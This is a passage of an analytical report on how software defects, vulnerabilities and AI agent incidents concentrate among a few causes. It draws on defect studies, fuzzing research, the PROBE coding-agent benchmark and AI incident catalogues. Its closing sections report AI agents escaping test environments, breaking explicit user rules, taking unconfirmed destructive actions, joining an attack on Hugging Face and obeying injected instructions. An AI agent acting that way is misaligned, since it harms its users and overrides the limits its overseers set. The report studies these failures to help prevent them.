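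In that 78%, a fix that changes five files counts as five fixes. Walkinshaw and Minku also counted all the files that programmers had to edit to make 80% of the fixes, which came to 32% of the files in the median project. When a fix involved one of the 20% of files fixed most often, usually fewer than half of the other files it involved were also in that 20%. They suggest that many of the most-fixed files aren't especially defective, but that so much other code depends on them that programmers must adjust them when making repairs elsewhere. If they are right, the 80/20 pattern describes where programmers edit code better than it describes where they made the mistakes.

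It is also not easy to predict which files will need the most fixes. A file's length correlated only weakly with its number of fixes (0.4), and its number of past changes correlated somewhat more strongly (0.6). Part of the second correlation is automatic, because every fix counts as a change.

### How scarcity, size and time affect the count

Some of the apparent concentration arises simply because there are too few defects to reach most of the code. In *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system*, Hopkins and Hatton (2019) studied a Fortran library of mathematical routines from the Numerical Algorithms Group (NAG) with about 30 years of defect records. Of the 2,181 routines they counted, 80% had never had a known defect. But there were only 645 defects in total, so about 74% of the routines would have had none even if the defects had been distributed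 purely at random.

The clustering is in the few routines with many defects. If defects were scattered at random, fewer than one routine would be expected to have four or more, but the library had 21. A routine had a 20% chance of having at least one defect. Routines with one known defect had a 25% chance of having a second, and those with three had a 47% chance of having a fourth. It therefore makes sense to recheck routines where a defect has already been found, but this would miss the two-thirds of defects (432 of 645) that were the first in their routine. Hopkins and Hatton tried 17 measurements of the code, including length and the number of decisions, and the best of them explained only a quarter of the variation in defects.

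The scarcity of bugs matters even more in *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025). The paper covers 16 projects from Defects4J and BugsInPy, two collections of reproducible bugs used to test debugging tools. On average, only 16% of the modules in the Java projects and 17% in the Python projects had any known fault, but the collections contain only some of each project's bugs. One of the projects, a charting library, has 26 bugs in the collection and about 573 modules, so if each bug affected only one module, at least 95% of the modules would have to be free of known faults.

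Most of the faulty modules had exactly one known fault. Callaghan and colleagues defined a hotspot as a module with more than double the faults of any less faulty module, and found only five hotspots, in four of the 16 projects. The faults were confined to a small part of the code but spread quite evenly within it, so a team that fixed only the worst module would usually have gained little.

The choice of modules can push the figure the other way. Galinac Grbac and colleagues included only new or modified modules with at least one reported fault. Adding the fault-free modules would have raised the share of faults in the worst 20%. This makes it risky to compare percentages from different studies, even when they all describe "the top 20% of modules".

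In Eclipse, a widely used programming tool, long source files had more defects per file than short ones but fewer per line. *The Distribution of Program Sizes and Its Implications* (Zhang, Tan and Marchesi, 2009) ranked the source files of three versions of Eclipse by length. The longest 20% held between 53% and 62% of the defects, depending on the version and on whether users or developers reported them before or after release. File lengths closely follow a log-normal distribution, and under the fitted curves the longest 20% of files contain about 70% of the code. An inspector who started with the longest files would therefore have to read about 70% of the code to reach at most 62% of the defects, which is worse than reading lines at random.

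In the five Ericsson mobile switching releases, a module's length predicted even its number of faults poorly, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.37. The worst modules had far more faults per line than the others, so inspecting them would have been worthwhile if anyone could have identified them.

In the Ericsson studies, the longer the researchers followed the software after release, the more concentrated the faults were. Galinac Grbac and colleagues suggest that faults which appear in operation may occupy fewer modules than those found in site tests. The three systems studied also differed in other ways, including their programming languages, so this is only a hint. Time also affects which faults are in the data. Callaghan and colleagues found that developers fixed many bugs on the day they appeared but left others in place for months or years. Most versions of a program had several known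 faults at once, typically three to ten.

Older files have also had longer to accumulate fixes, which could produce a small group of much-fixed files even if every file attracted fixes at the same rate. *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026), a post on software researcher Derek Jones's blog, Shape of Code, describes how two AI coding agents re-examined some of Walkinshaw and Minku's projects. Both agents named file age as an important missing factor, and Jones concluded that without it the data cannot settle whether the 80/20 split is real. He hypothesizes that the split reflects use, because people run some parts of a program far more than others and report faults only in the parts they run.

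### Whether the tail follows a power law

Murgia, Concas and colleagues (2009), in *An Analysis of Bug Distribution in Object Oriented Systems*, looked at the worst files more closely. They counted the bugs in each file of Eclipse and of NetBeans, another programming tool, over several releases. Among the files with many bugs, the chance that a file has at least x bugs fell roughly as

x^(−(γ − 1))

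with γ between 2.5 and 3.5. They describe the 80/20 rule as a consequence of this power law, but the exponents don't produce it. Under a pure power law, those values of γ give the worst fifth of files between 38% and 58% of the bugs, and 80% requires γ to be about 2.2. Where a system does reach 80%, the many files with few or no bugs must supply the difference.

The number of files each bug touched also had a power-law tail, and a heavier one, with γ between 2.2 and 2.9. Most bugs affected one or a few files, but some affected hundreds. The "bugs" in both counts include requests for new features, and the affected files include some that programmers changed only as a side effect, so coding mistakes account for only part of either tail.

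In earlier work, Zhang found that a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use to model the lifetimes of components, fits the bugs in Eclipse's packages better than a power law. A Weibull tail eventually falls faster than any power law. Murgia and colleagues respond that the two are often impossible to tell apart in real data. The dispute hardly matters for the share of bugs in the fifth of files with the most bugs, because anyone with the data can count that share directly.

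Predictions of the worst case depend heavily on the exponent γ. Murgia and colleagues give the expected number of bugs in the worst of n files as n^(1/(γ − 1)). For the 13,221 files in Eclipse 3.2, the formula predicts about 560 bugs in the worst file if γ is 2.5 and about 45 if γ is 3.5. Both values of γ lie within the range they measured. If thousands of files with years of records leave the worst case this uncertain, a fit to a few hundred AI incidents will be of very little use for predicting the worst incident.

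### Few defects cause most failures

The main evidence that some software defects cause failures far more often than others is still Adams's 1984 analysis of IBM's mainframe software, which estimated how often each known defect would cause trouble for a customer. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A customer with one machine would almost certainly never encounter a given fault of this kind, but if 10,000 machines ran all year, each such fault would cause about two failures a year.

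Adams examined whether customers should install fixes for defects they had not yet encountered, given that fixes can introduce new defects. Adams concluded that most of the benefit came from removing a small number of high-rate defects, which turn up early in a product's life. For most defects found later, the typical customer was better off waiting to install a fix until the defect caused trouble.

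Fixing a rare defect can cause more failures than it prevents. Removing a defect that causes a failure once in 5,000 years prevents 0.0002 failures a year on one machine. If the fix has a 1% chance of introducing a defect that causes a failure once in ten years, it adds an expected 0.001 failures a year, five times what it prevents. Littlewood and Strigini note more generally that there is no upper limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability.

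Littlewood and Strigini also show how unequal failure rates affect debugging. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability had improved 3.6-fold, but total testing time had grown 11.7-fold. Under the power law for residual risk, R(t) ∝ t^(a−1), this implies a ≈ 0.5, the same value Brady and colleagues found for the more frequent bugs in Adams's data. This is only one program, and the reliability figures come from a fitted model, but they report consistently seeing diminishing returns in their other work.

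Good data of this kind are rare because someone has to record how much people use the software. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls Adams's data set tiny but notes that it is one of the few public ones with usage figures. IBM had those figures because it charged customers for machine time.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by running the programs themselves. *Software reliability*, a report on programs that researchers ran repeatedly with random inputs, found that failure rates differed widely between individual errors. As the researchers corrected errors, the logarithm of the overall failure rate fell almost in a straight line, so each correction removed about the same proportion of the remaining failures. In a similar experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, described in Shape of Code, one coding mistake caused about 80% of the wrong outputs and a second caused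 16%. Fixing the first leaves about 20% and fixing the second leaves about 4%, so each fix removes about four-fifths of the remainder. Programs like these perform a single task in a few hundred lines, and larger ones with many functions may not follow this pattern as closely.

Industry figures show a similar pattern. Walkinshaw and Minku quote Microsoft's chief executive as saying in 2002 that about 20% of bugs caused 80% of errors and 1% caused half of them. The two numbers roughly fit the same Pareto distribution, but they come from an executive's remark, not a published study.

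Of the three versions of the 80/20 rule, this is the most useful to a developer, because each high-rate defect is a specific thing to fix. It also explains how the original Ericsson study could find that modules with many pre-release faults caused almost no trouble in operation. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* connects that finding with Adams's. The link is that a team can remove many faults that would hardly ever have caused a failure, so a falling bug count is weak evidence of a safer product.

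Adams's advice to leave rare defects alone depends on how much each failure costs. Among 10,000 customers, a defect that makes each customer's system fail once in 5,000 years causes an average of two failures a year. If each failure deletes a $700,000 database, the customers together lose an average of $1.4 million a year.

### Few vulnerabilities are exploited

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker could exploit. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, more than twice the total for 2025, according to findings from the security firm VulnCheck that the technology site Clubic reported that month. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

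Exploitation appears far more concentrated than 80/20, which gives security teams a good reason to patch the exploited flaws first. But the share stayed at 1.4% while the number of vulnerabilities doubled, so the number exploited also doubled, to roughly 1,400 in 2026. If attackers had been working from a fixed short list, the share would have fallen to about 0.7%. Because it held steady, the list seems to grow with the number of known flaws.

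The share for 2026 may still rise, because exploitation is recorded only when someone detects it, and a flaw published in October has had little time to attract attackers by November. An intruder who already has one reliable way into a product also has no reason to use a second, but may well do so once the vendor closes the first. The other 98.6% of flaws therefore can't be dismissed as nearly harmless, as a fault triggered once in 5,000 years can.

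### What carries over to LLM applications

Much of an LLM application is conventional code. The program that serves the model, the libraries that connect it to tools and the agent's control loop are all divided into files, and there is no reason to expect their defects to be distributed differently from those in Eclipse. Many bugs in such code crash the program or return an error. The user notices at once and usually loses only time. Counting these bugs by root cause may help a team make its product more reliable, but it would be of little use for understanding failures such as invented refund terms or leaked personal data, which can occur even when all the code works as intended.

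The model's own failures can't be traced to a file. When a chatbot gives illegal advice, no one can point to a faulty line, because the answer depends on billions of numerical weights, the prompt and the user's question. Counting failures by file would also be misleading. Developers often respond to a bad answer by editing the system prompt, so that one file would collect most of the fixes. Walkinshaw and Minku suspect a milder form of this in their most-fixed files, where edits may gather in the code that everything else depends on rather than where the problem began.

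A developer can still look for the places where a failure could have been stopped. For the booking agent, these might be the payment tool, the email reader or the database connection. There are far fewer such places than possible mistakes by the model, and the developer can set a permission or require a confirmation at each one. Ranking them by the harm that passed through them would be the closest equivalent to finding the modules with the most defects. The defect studies offer some support for this approach, but the original Ericsson study suggests that the component with the most trouble in testing may not be the one that causes trouble in use.

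The finding that failure rates vary enormously between defects should carry over better, because it doesn't depend on files. A developer who groups logged failures by cause and fixes the most frequent causes first is following Adams's reasoning. That reasoning assumes stable failure rates, so it is less reliable against attackers or after the model changes.

An experiment described in Shape of Code gives another reason to expect some common causes of failure across products. Coding agents wrote 59 programs to the same specification that Nagel and Skrivan had used, and fourteen of the programs gave exactly 421 wrong outputs on the same million inputs. Among the fourteen, a Rust program by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Pascal program by OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex also had error counts within two of each other on each of five other sets of inputs. The two models had apparently made nearly the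 same mistake, although Jones had not yet traced it. The experiment tested the code that models write, not how they behave with users. If models share other weaknesses too, a fix that one developer finds may help many others, but using a second model to check the first will catch fewer failures than the second model's error rate suggests.

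## Whether searches for software bugs run dry

Bug reports arrive more slowly when a program has few bugs left, but also when people stop looking. Public records usually show the reports but not the effort that went into finding the bugs. Researchers have therefore argued for two decades about whether finding security flaws uses up the supply. If it does, a developer who keeps testing will eventually have a safer product. If it doesn't, the money for testing may be better spent on limiting the damage any flaw can do.

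### The dispute over operating systems

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) looked for depletion in a vulnerability index run by the US standards agency NIST. In four operating-system releases, with between 39 and 111 known flaws each, the rate of discovery did not fall significantly. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the flaws produced a downward curve, on which half are found in about 2.8 years, but pooling exaggerates depletion because recent software cannot yet have any old flaws. The most severe flaws ran out slightly more slowly than the rest.

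Rescorla concluded that publishing flaws might do more harm than good. Once a flaw is public, attackers can use it against every machine whose owner has not yet installed the fix. If the finder keeps quiet, that damage occurs only if an attacker finds the same flaw later. Let p be the probability of that happening. Publishing then reduces the expected damage only if

p × (damage before publication + damage after it) > damage after it

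If the supply of flaws is practically endless, p is close to zero and the condition fails. Rescorla noted that the calculation changes when a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it. Developers of LLM applications often can, because they run the applications on their own servers.

The argument also assumes that people find flaws in random order. In a mailing-list debate about the paper, one participant objected that different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that nobody had studied the question enough.

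*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) repeated the test on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. Rescorla's index often gave the wrong age for a flaw, so Ozment and Schechter traced each one through the history of the source code. Over 7.5 years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 62% of which were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second.

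The decline was slow. The median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only one fitted the data acceptably. In that model, the number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of time. The fitted rate of discovery fell from one old flaw every 20 days to one every 42. If the same curve continued, halving the rate again would take about 14 more years. The model also put the share of old flaws already found at 67.6%, but a logarithmic curve has no final total, so this percentage deserves less weight than the falling rate.

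The two studies conflict less than they seem. OpenBSD's decline became statistically significant only after about six years, and Rescorla had only about three years of data for two of the four releases. The other two, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, had nearly seven years of data and still showed no clear decline. Perhaps depletion is visible only where developers work hard to remove vulnerabilities. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline for OpenBSD, which the larger data set corrected. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. It found that both products became less vulnerable with time, although newer code was not necessarily more secure.

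This evidence does not establish why reports fell. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not measure how many people were searching, for how long or with what skill. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software and to the Tomcat web server changed in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have produced more fixes, or more flaws may have drawn in more people.

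### What another bug costs a fuzzer

Fuzzing avoids the problem of unmeasured effort, because a fuzzer's effort is the number of inputs it generates. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that each additional vulnerability required multiplying the number of machines. Finding the same vulnerabilities again was much easier, since 512 times as many machines could repeat nearly six hours of discoveries in under a minute.

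Böhme and Falk simulated 512 machines by taking the records of ordinary runs and dividing all the times by 512. This assumes that the machines share everything they learn immediately, so real machines would do worse. The evidence on vulnerabilities is also narrower than the total suggests, since it comes from 25 programs with one known flaw each. For the other programs, Böhme and Falk counted crashes or measured how much of the code the fuzzer had reached.

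Böhme and Falk attribute this to bugs being spread evenly over failure rates, which is the a = 0 case in the theory of testing and fixing. Each doubling of effort then finds about the same number of new bugs. In a simulation with 1,000 bugs spread this way, the number found rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines. They point out that the rule fails if all the bugs are equally likely or only one is left.

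With this even spread, each doubling of effort also halves the residual risk. Reliability can therefore improve steadily even though the effort needed to find each new bug grows exponentially. Each later bug matters less because it would have caused fewer failures.

Attackers change that conclusion, because they can trigger a rare bug as often as they like. Under the same model, an attacker who independently runs the same fuzzer with the same budget can expect to find as many new bugs as the defender would have found by doubling the search. In Rescorla's data, severe flaws ran out no faster than the others, which is another reason not to assume that late finds are harmless.

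The curve also describes only one search method. Security researchers who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk on Twitter argued that better fuzzers change the odds of finding each bug. For example, one said that a fuzzer that uses the grammar of its input files reaches more code with a fraction of the computing power. A new tool can therefore find more bugs even when an earlier search has nearly stopped finding them.

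New people can have the same effect. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*. They found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in any one company's scheme, so a scheme gains from recruiting new researchers. When a company's regular testers find fewer and fewer bugs, the product may still contain many that others would find. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) describes the benefits of bounties as still hard to quantify.

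### What coding agents find

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI coding agents can find the bugs that a program's maintainers will later fix. It uses copies of 20 open-source projects from 1 January 2025 and 2,457 bugs in those copies that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The agents searched the copies without internet access or any record of later changes.

An agent told only to audit a whole project reported a few bugs and found fewer than 1% of the 2,457 bugs. Paina and colleagues therefore divided the projects into 740 groups of files and gave each group its own session, which raised the yield about tenfold. The best run across ten models, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8% of the bugs.

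That run reported 8,285 findings, of which only 6.7% matched a bug that maintainers had fixed. Most of the others also seem to be real. A panel of language models, instructed to demonstrate each bug with a working example, judged about 85% of a sample valid. One of the researchers graded 180 of the sampled findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, accepting 103, rejecting 34 and remaining unsure about 43. Excluding the unsure cases, the researcher accepted 75%. Even at that rate, the agents found thousands of real bugs that maintainers had left unfixed for 18 months.

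The agents found a different mix of bugs from the one the maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while failures to handle a supported kind of input made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only in a particular environment, or only when a person looks at the output. Paina and colleagues suggest that people notice failures while using a program, whereas agents mainly read the code and notice faulty logic. Even within one type of bug, the findings from repeated runs of the same agent typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes.

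Maintainers' fixes are an imperfect measure of what hurts users, since maintainers can fix only what they know about and have time for. The list of fixes also contains errors, and a manual check rejected 12 of 100 entries. But the unfixed bugs differ from the fixed ones, which suggests that lack of time isn't the only reason maintainers leave bugs alone. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would still be unfixed after ten years.

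### A stable core and a long tail of findings

Two of the models searched all 20 projects several times, which shows how much repeating a search adds. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, made ten runs with about 2,600 distinct findings each. Between any two runs, on average only 57% of one run's findings also appeared in the other. The first five runs together produced 5,689 distinct findings, and the next five raised the total to 7,472.

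Paina and colleagues compared three explanations for how often each finding recurred. The p-value is the chance of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the explanation were correct, so a tiny value is strong evidence against the explanation.

| Model of discovery | What it assumes | p-value for ten Luna runs | Total findings it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | A finite pool in which every finding is equally likely | below 10⁻⁹⁹ | 7,577 |
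| Beta-binomial | A finite pool in which some findings are likelier than others | about 10⁻⁸² | no reliable estimate |
| Stable-beta process | An endless pool with ever more findings at ever lower probabilities | 0.064 | infinite |

If every finding were equally likely, ten runs would have turned up nearly all of them, and the later runs would have added very little. The second model allows for unequal chances but could not match both the findings that appeared in every run and the many that appeared only once. The stable-beta process matched both. It also fitted five runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (p = 0.36), while the other two models again did not fit.

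In the stable-beta process, the number of findings with probability near a small p is proportional to p^(−1−σ), the same form as in the theory of testing and fixing, with σ in place of a. The fitted values of σ are 0.29 for Luna and 0.26 for Muse Spark, so rare findings outnumber common ones by more than in Böhme and Falk's even spread. The number of distinct findings then grows roughly as the number of runs to the power σ, which is Heaps' law again.

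On the fitted curve for Luna, each run adds fewer new findings than the last, but the number never reaches zero. The second run adds about 1,140, the tenth about 295 and, if the pattern holds that far, the hundredth about 55. A hundred runs would then produce about 16,700 distinct findings, only 2.2 times as many as ten runs.

A fixed version of a program contains a finite number of bugs, so if new findings really kept appearing forever, nearly all the late ones would have to be false alarms. The fit includes both true and false findings, and ten runs are too few to distinguish an infinite pool of findings from a very large one. The fit is good evidence that repeating the search will keep producing new reports, but much weaker evidence that it will keep finding new bugs.

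Even if the number of bugs is finite, it can be hard to estimate. Paina and colleagues fitted three curves to the rate at which maintainers fixed the old bugs. The curves gave similar results for the 18 months of data and fairly similar forecasts for ten years, between about 7,200 and 9,400 bugs fixed. But their estimates of the total that maintainers would ever fix were 13,030, 15,089 and 747,859, with the highest coming from the log-normal curve, which fitted best.

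The repeated runs also help answer the question that Rescorla left open. Among bugs that maintainers had fixed, another model's search had an 87% chance of finding those that Luna found in all nine runs, but only a 5% chance of finding those that Luna never found. Different AI models therefore find much the same core of bugs, and an attacker with a similar agent would probably find it too. In Rescorla's formula, p is high for the core and low for the rare findings, so fixing the core is urgent.

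Recurring findings are also slightly more likely to match a maintainer's fix. Among findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs, 10.5% matched a fix, compared with 7% in a typical run. A developer could sort a long list by recurrence as an easy first step, but about nine in ten of even the most persistent findings matched no fix.

### When fixing becomes the bottleneck

Bug reports are now very cheap to produce. One Luna run cost about $15, or roughly half a cent per finding. Using a panel of models to check whether findings were real cost 86 cents per finding, about 160 times as much. That doesn't include the cost of writing, testing or releasing a fix.

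Public figures from 2026 show that well-funded vendors can fix many security flaws, while others lag far behind. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found in other people's software. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026), so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the rest may have been reported recently, and some may have fixes that aren't recorded in the ledger.

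Progress on the flaws in the ledger seems to be limited by the work of fixing them. Microsoft's count shows that a company can fix far more flaws when it owns the code and can pay for the work, which many open-source maintainers can't afford. Neither figure shows how many flaws are left. Applying a powerful new method to old code would likely produce a burst of discoveries whether the supply of flaws was nearly exhausted or barely touched. It would be evidence of depletion if the same tools, searching the same code with the same effort, found fewer flaws over time.

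Judging by PROBE, the conventional code in an LLM application probably contains many real bugs that its users will never complain about. If the developer's team can fix 50 bugs a month and an agent reports 2,600 in one run, a better search adds little until the team can choose well among the reports. Sorting them by how often they recur favours the bugs that other agents would find, but it does not measure harm. The bug that lets the booking agent delete its live database might appear in only one run out of ten. The team therefore also has to consider what each bug could do with the application's permissions.

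## What public incident records show about causes

Public incident records contain failures that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting, whereas an audit by a coding agent can turn up thousands of bugs, most of which will never affect a user. Researchers, vendors and ordinary users tend to report different failures, so a record's ranking of causes depends on how much each group contributed and may not be the best order in which to fix them.

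### What each record counts

Anyone can submit a news report of alleged harm or a near miss to the AI Incident Database, and editors group reports about the same event into one incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025. Almost all the reports were in English, and a handful of people, mainly current or former editors, had each submitted hundreds. News stories rarely contain enough technical detail to establish a cause. The editors have tried to fill this gap by collecting responses from the companies involved, but only five of the 163 reports tagged as responses were official statements from a developer or deployer, and none explained what the company would do differently.

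The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the database's incidents into seven domains of risk, such as privacy or misinformation, and adds no incidents of its own. The domains are types of risk, not root causes. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the model also writes a short reason for each decision so that people can trace mistakes. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight models classified the same ten incidents. Several models matched the experts' agreed domains at least as often as the experts had initially matched each other. But with ten incidents, one changed label moves the agreement rate by ten percentage points.

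The Agent Incident Registry holds 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Its curators searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories and court records, and merged 602 candidates into these records. Every record needs a source that the curators could open and a supporting quotation. Many records are not incidents in the sense used here, because they describe weaknesses that researchers reported but nobody exploited. *The Agent Incident Registry* discloses that its authors have a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents.

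ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues' catalogue, is the most useful of the four for studying causes. It covers events first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 in which an agent's action through a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. AI agents found 253 reports in six rounds of web searches, and other agents compared each one with the most detailed source available. These agents corrected details in 76 reports, usually a number, a date or a model name, and found two more that sources contradicted. In one of those two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

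Of the 244 reports that passed this check, 199 were eligible. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents caused by a vendor's own infrastructure or by an agent's malicious owner, and those nobody could reproduce without training a model. They wanted incidents they could rebuild and test, so the catalogue omits some harm that agents caused.

Both agent records list each event once, whatever its size. In July 2026, about 700 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ROGUE-AI lists this as one incident, just as it does when an assistant deletes one person's emails.

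### Why the broad databases are a poor guide for developers

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* lists more incidents under malicious actors than under any other domain, with AI system failures and limitations second. The current page gives no percentages for the domains, but an earlier version put the two largest at 35% and 22%. Most of the malicious incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Most application developers can do little about this category. For example, the maker of a booking agent can't prevent a scam that somebody runs with another company's voice generator. Systems that generate video, voices or images account for about half of all reported incidents, according to the repository's page on trends.

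The ranking has also changed. In an older snapshot of 988 classified incidents from the AI Incident Database, lack of capability or robustness was the largest subcategory, with 253 incidents, and fraud had 193. The tracker later listed 329 fraud incidents out of a total of about 1,200. If the model classified the older incidents the same way both times, fraud made up well over half of the additions.

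Some of the apparent patterns come from the editors' choices. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 into ten groups. Scams were the largest group, with 27 incidents, followed by political influence with 25. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and then searched back through the local news. Without that search, the political group would have had 11 incidents and tied for sixth. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

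Three of the ten groups consist mainly of incidents involving LLM applications. They cover invented citations and other errors in formal documents (19 incidents), chatbot conversations linked to violence or self-harm (11), and agents and cybersecurity (11). Together they make up 28% of the batch, but this overstates the share because the last group includes cases of criminals using AI to run ransomware.

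Invented citations and similar errors are the largest of these three groups, but only six of the 199 incidents in ROGUE-AI involve fabrication. An invented court case causes harm when a lawyer files it, without the model acting through a tool, so it would not normally qualify for ROGUE-AI. Developers of legal research assistants therefore need to look at different records from developers of coding agents.

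### Nine causes or 38 classes

Two language models from different vendors labelled each ROGUE-AI incident with a root cause, and a third chose the label when the first two differed. The table shows the results for all 199 incidents and for the 72 that harmed real people or organisations outside a demonstration.

| Root cause | What the agent did | All incidents | Harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
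| Untrusted instruction | Obeyed text from a web page, email or other outside source | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Left the scope of its task, for example by escaping a test environment | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, file path, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
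| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 | 7 |
| Four other causes | Used a malicious tool, stated false facts, made an error worse or gave in to persuasion | 30 | 9 |
| Total | | 199 | 72 |

The four largest causes account for 161 of the 199 incidents, or 81%. Adding malicious tools and packages, which make up 21 of the 30 incidents in the "other" row, brings the total to 91%. The incidents are clearly concentrated, but less than the 81% makes them seem, because any four of the nine causes would account for 44% if all were equally common.

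Some of this concentration comes from the labelling rules. The models had to choose from a fixed list of causes, so they would have put a new kind of failure under an existing heading. They also used "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fitted. Because the list could not grow, its shortness is weak evidence that agents fail in only a few ways.

Wang and colleagues also classify incidents more finely, by both setting and cause. Ten settings and nine causes give 90 possible combinations, 38 of which appear as classes. The next table groups these classes by size.

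| Incidents in each class | Number of classes | Incidents | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 27 | 8 | 131 | 131 (66%) |
| 4 to 6 | 7 | 33 | 164 (82%) |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 173 (87%) |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 185 (93%) |
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 199 (100%) |

The eight largest classes account for 66% of the incidents. Reaching 80% takes 14 classes, which together have 160 incidents. A team trying to cover every setting would therefore need far more fixes than the nine causes suggest, unless the same fix worked in several settings.

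The earlier Good–Turing estimate comes from the 14 classes with a single incident, which give a chance of 14/199, or about 7%, that the next incident belongs to a new class. The Chao1 estimator adds 14²/(2 × 6), or about 16, unseen classes to the 38 already seen, for a total of about 54. Since the settings and causes both come from fixed lists, each unseen class would be a familiar cause in a setting where nobody has recorded it yet. For example, a problem that developers of coding agents had dealt with for years might be new to the developer of a payment agent.

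These estimates assume that each incident is an independent draw from an unchanging distribution, but the catalogue was not compiled that way. In the first round of searches, each of eight AI agents looked for incidents in one area of agent use, so they may have found incidents in rare settings that a random sample would have missed. Journalists also prefer surprising stories, so they may report a new kind of failure but not another deleted database. Both effects add classes with a single incident and raise the Good–Turing estimate. Researchers lower it when they demonstrate the same attack on several coding agents.

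Even a random sample of 199 would be too small for a precise answer. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier proved an error margin that holds for any distribution, and at this sample size it is about 36 percentage points. That guarantees only that the chance of a new class is below about 43%.

Most developers, however, work in only one setting, and incidents within a single setting are more concentrated. The two most common causes account for 48 of the 67 incidents with coding agents, 15 of the 17 with browser agents and 16 of the 17 with enterprise agents. Across all settings, the two leading causes in each account for 164 of the 199 incidents, or 82%, whereas the two leading causes in the whole catalogue account for only 55%. This fits Arbuzov and colleagues' suggestion that a particular deployment may have a small set of failures even when the wider domain does not. The support is modest because some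 settings have ten incidents or fewer and the calculation picks the leading causes in hindsight.

### Researchers, vendors and users report different failures

The 199 incidents include 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products. Another 28 come from vendors' own evaluations and 10 from reports on attack campaigns. The other 72 caused harm in the wild.

Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 incidents with harm in the wild. Of those 72 incidents, 62 involved no attacker. Acting on the wrong target and unchecked authority caused 44 of the 72 (61%). In one, a coding agent destroyed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. In another, an email assistant lost the instruction only to suggest deletions when it compressed its record of a long conversation, and it deleted over 200 emails.

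The kinds of damage differ too. Demonstrations of prompt injection most often disclosed data (44 of 76). Real-world incidents most often caused data loss (32 of 72), and only 10 disclosed any data.

The three most common causes in the whole catalogue are untrusted instructions, unchecked authority and goal overreach. They account for 68% of all incidents but only 46% of incidents with harm in the wild. Replacing untrusted instructions with wrong targets raises the second share to 75%. A few causes account for most incidents in both groups, but they are not all the same causes, so a developer who used the whole catalogue to decide what to fix could overlook a major cause of harm in the wild.

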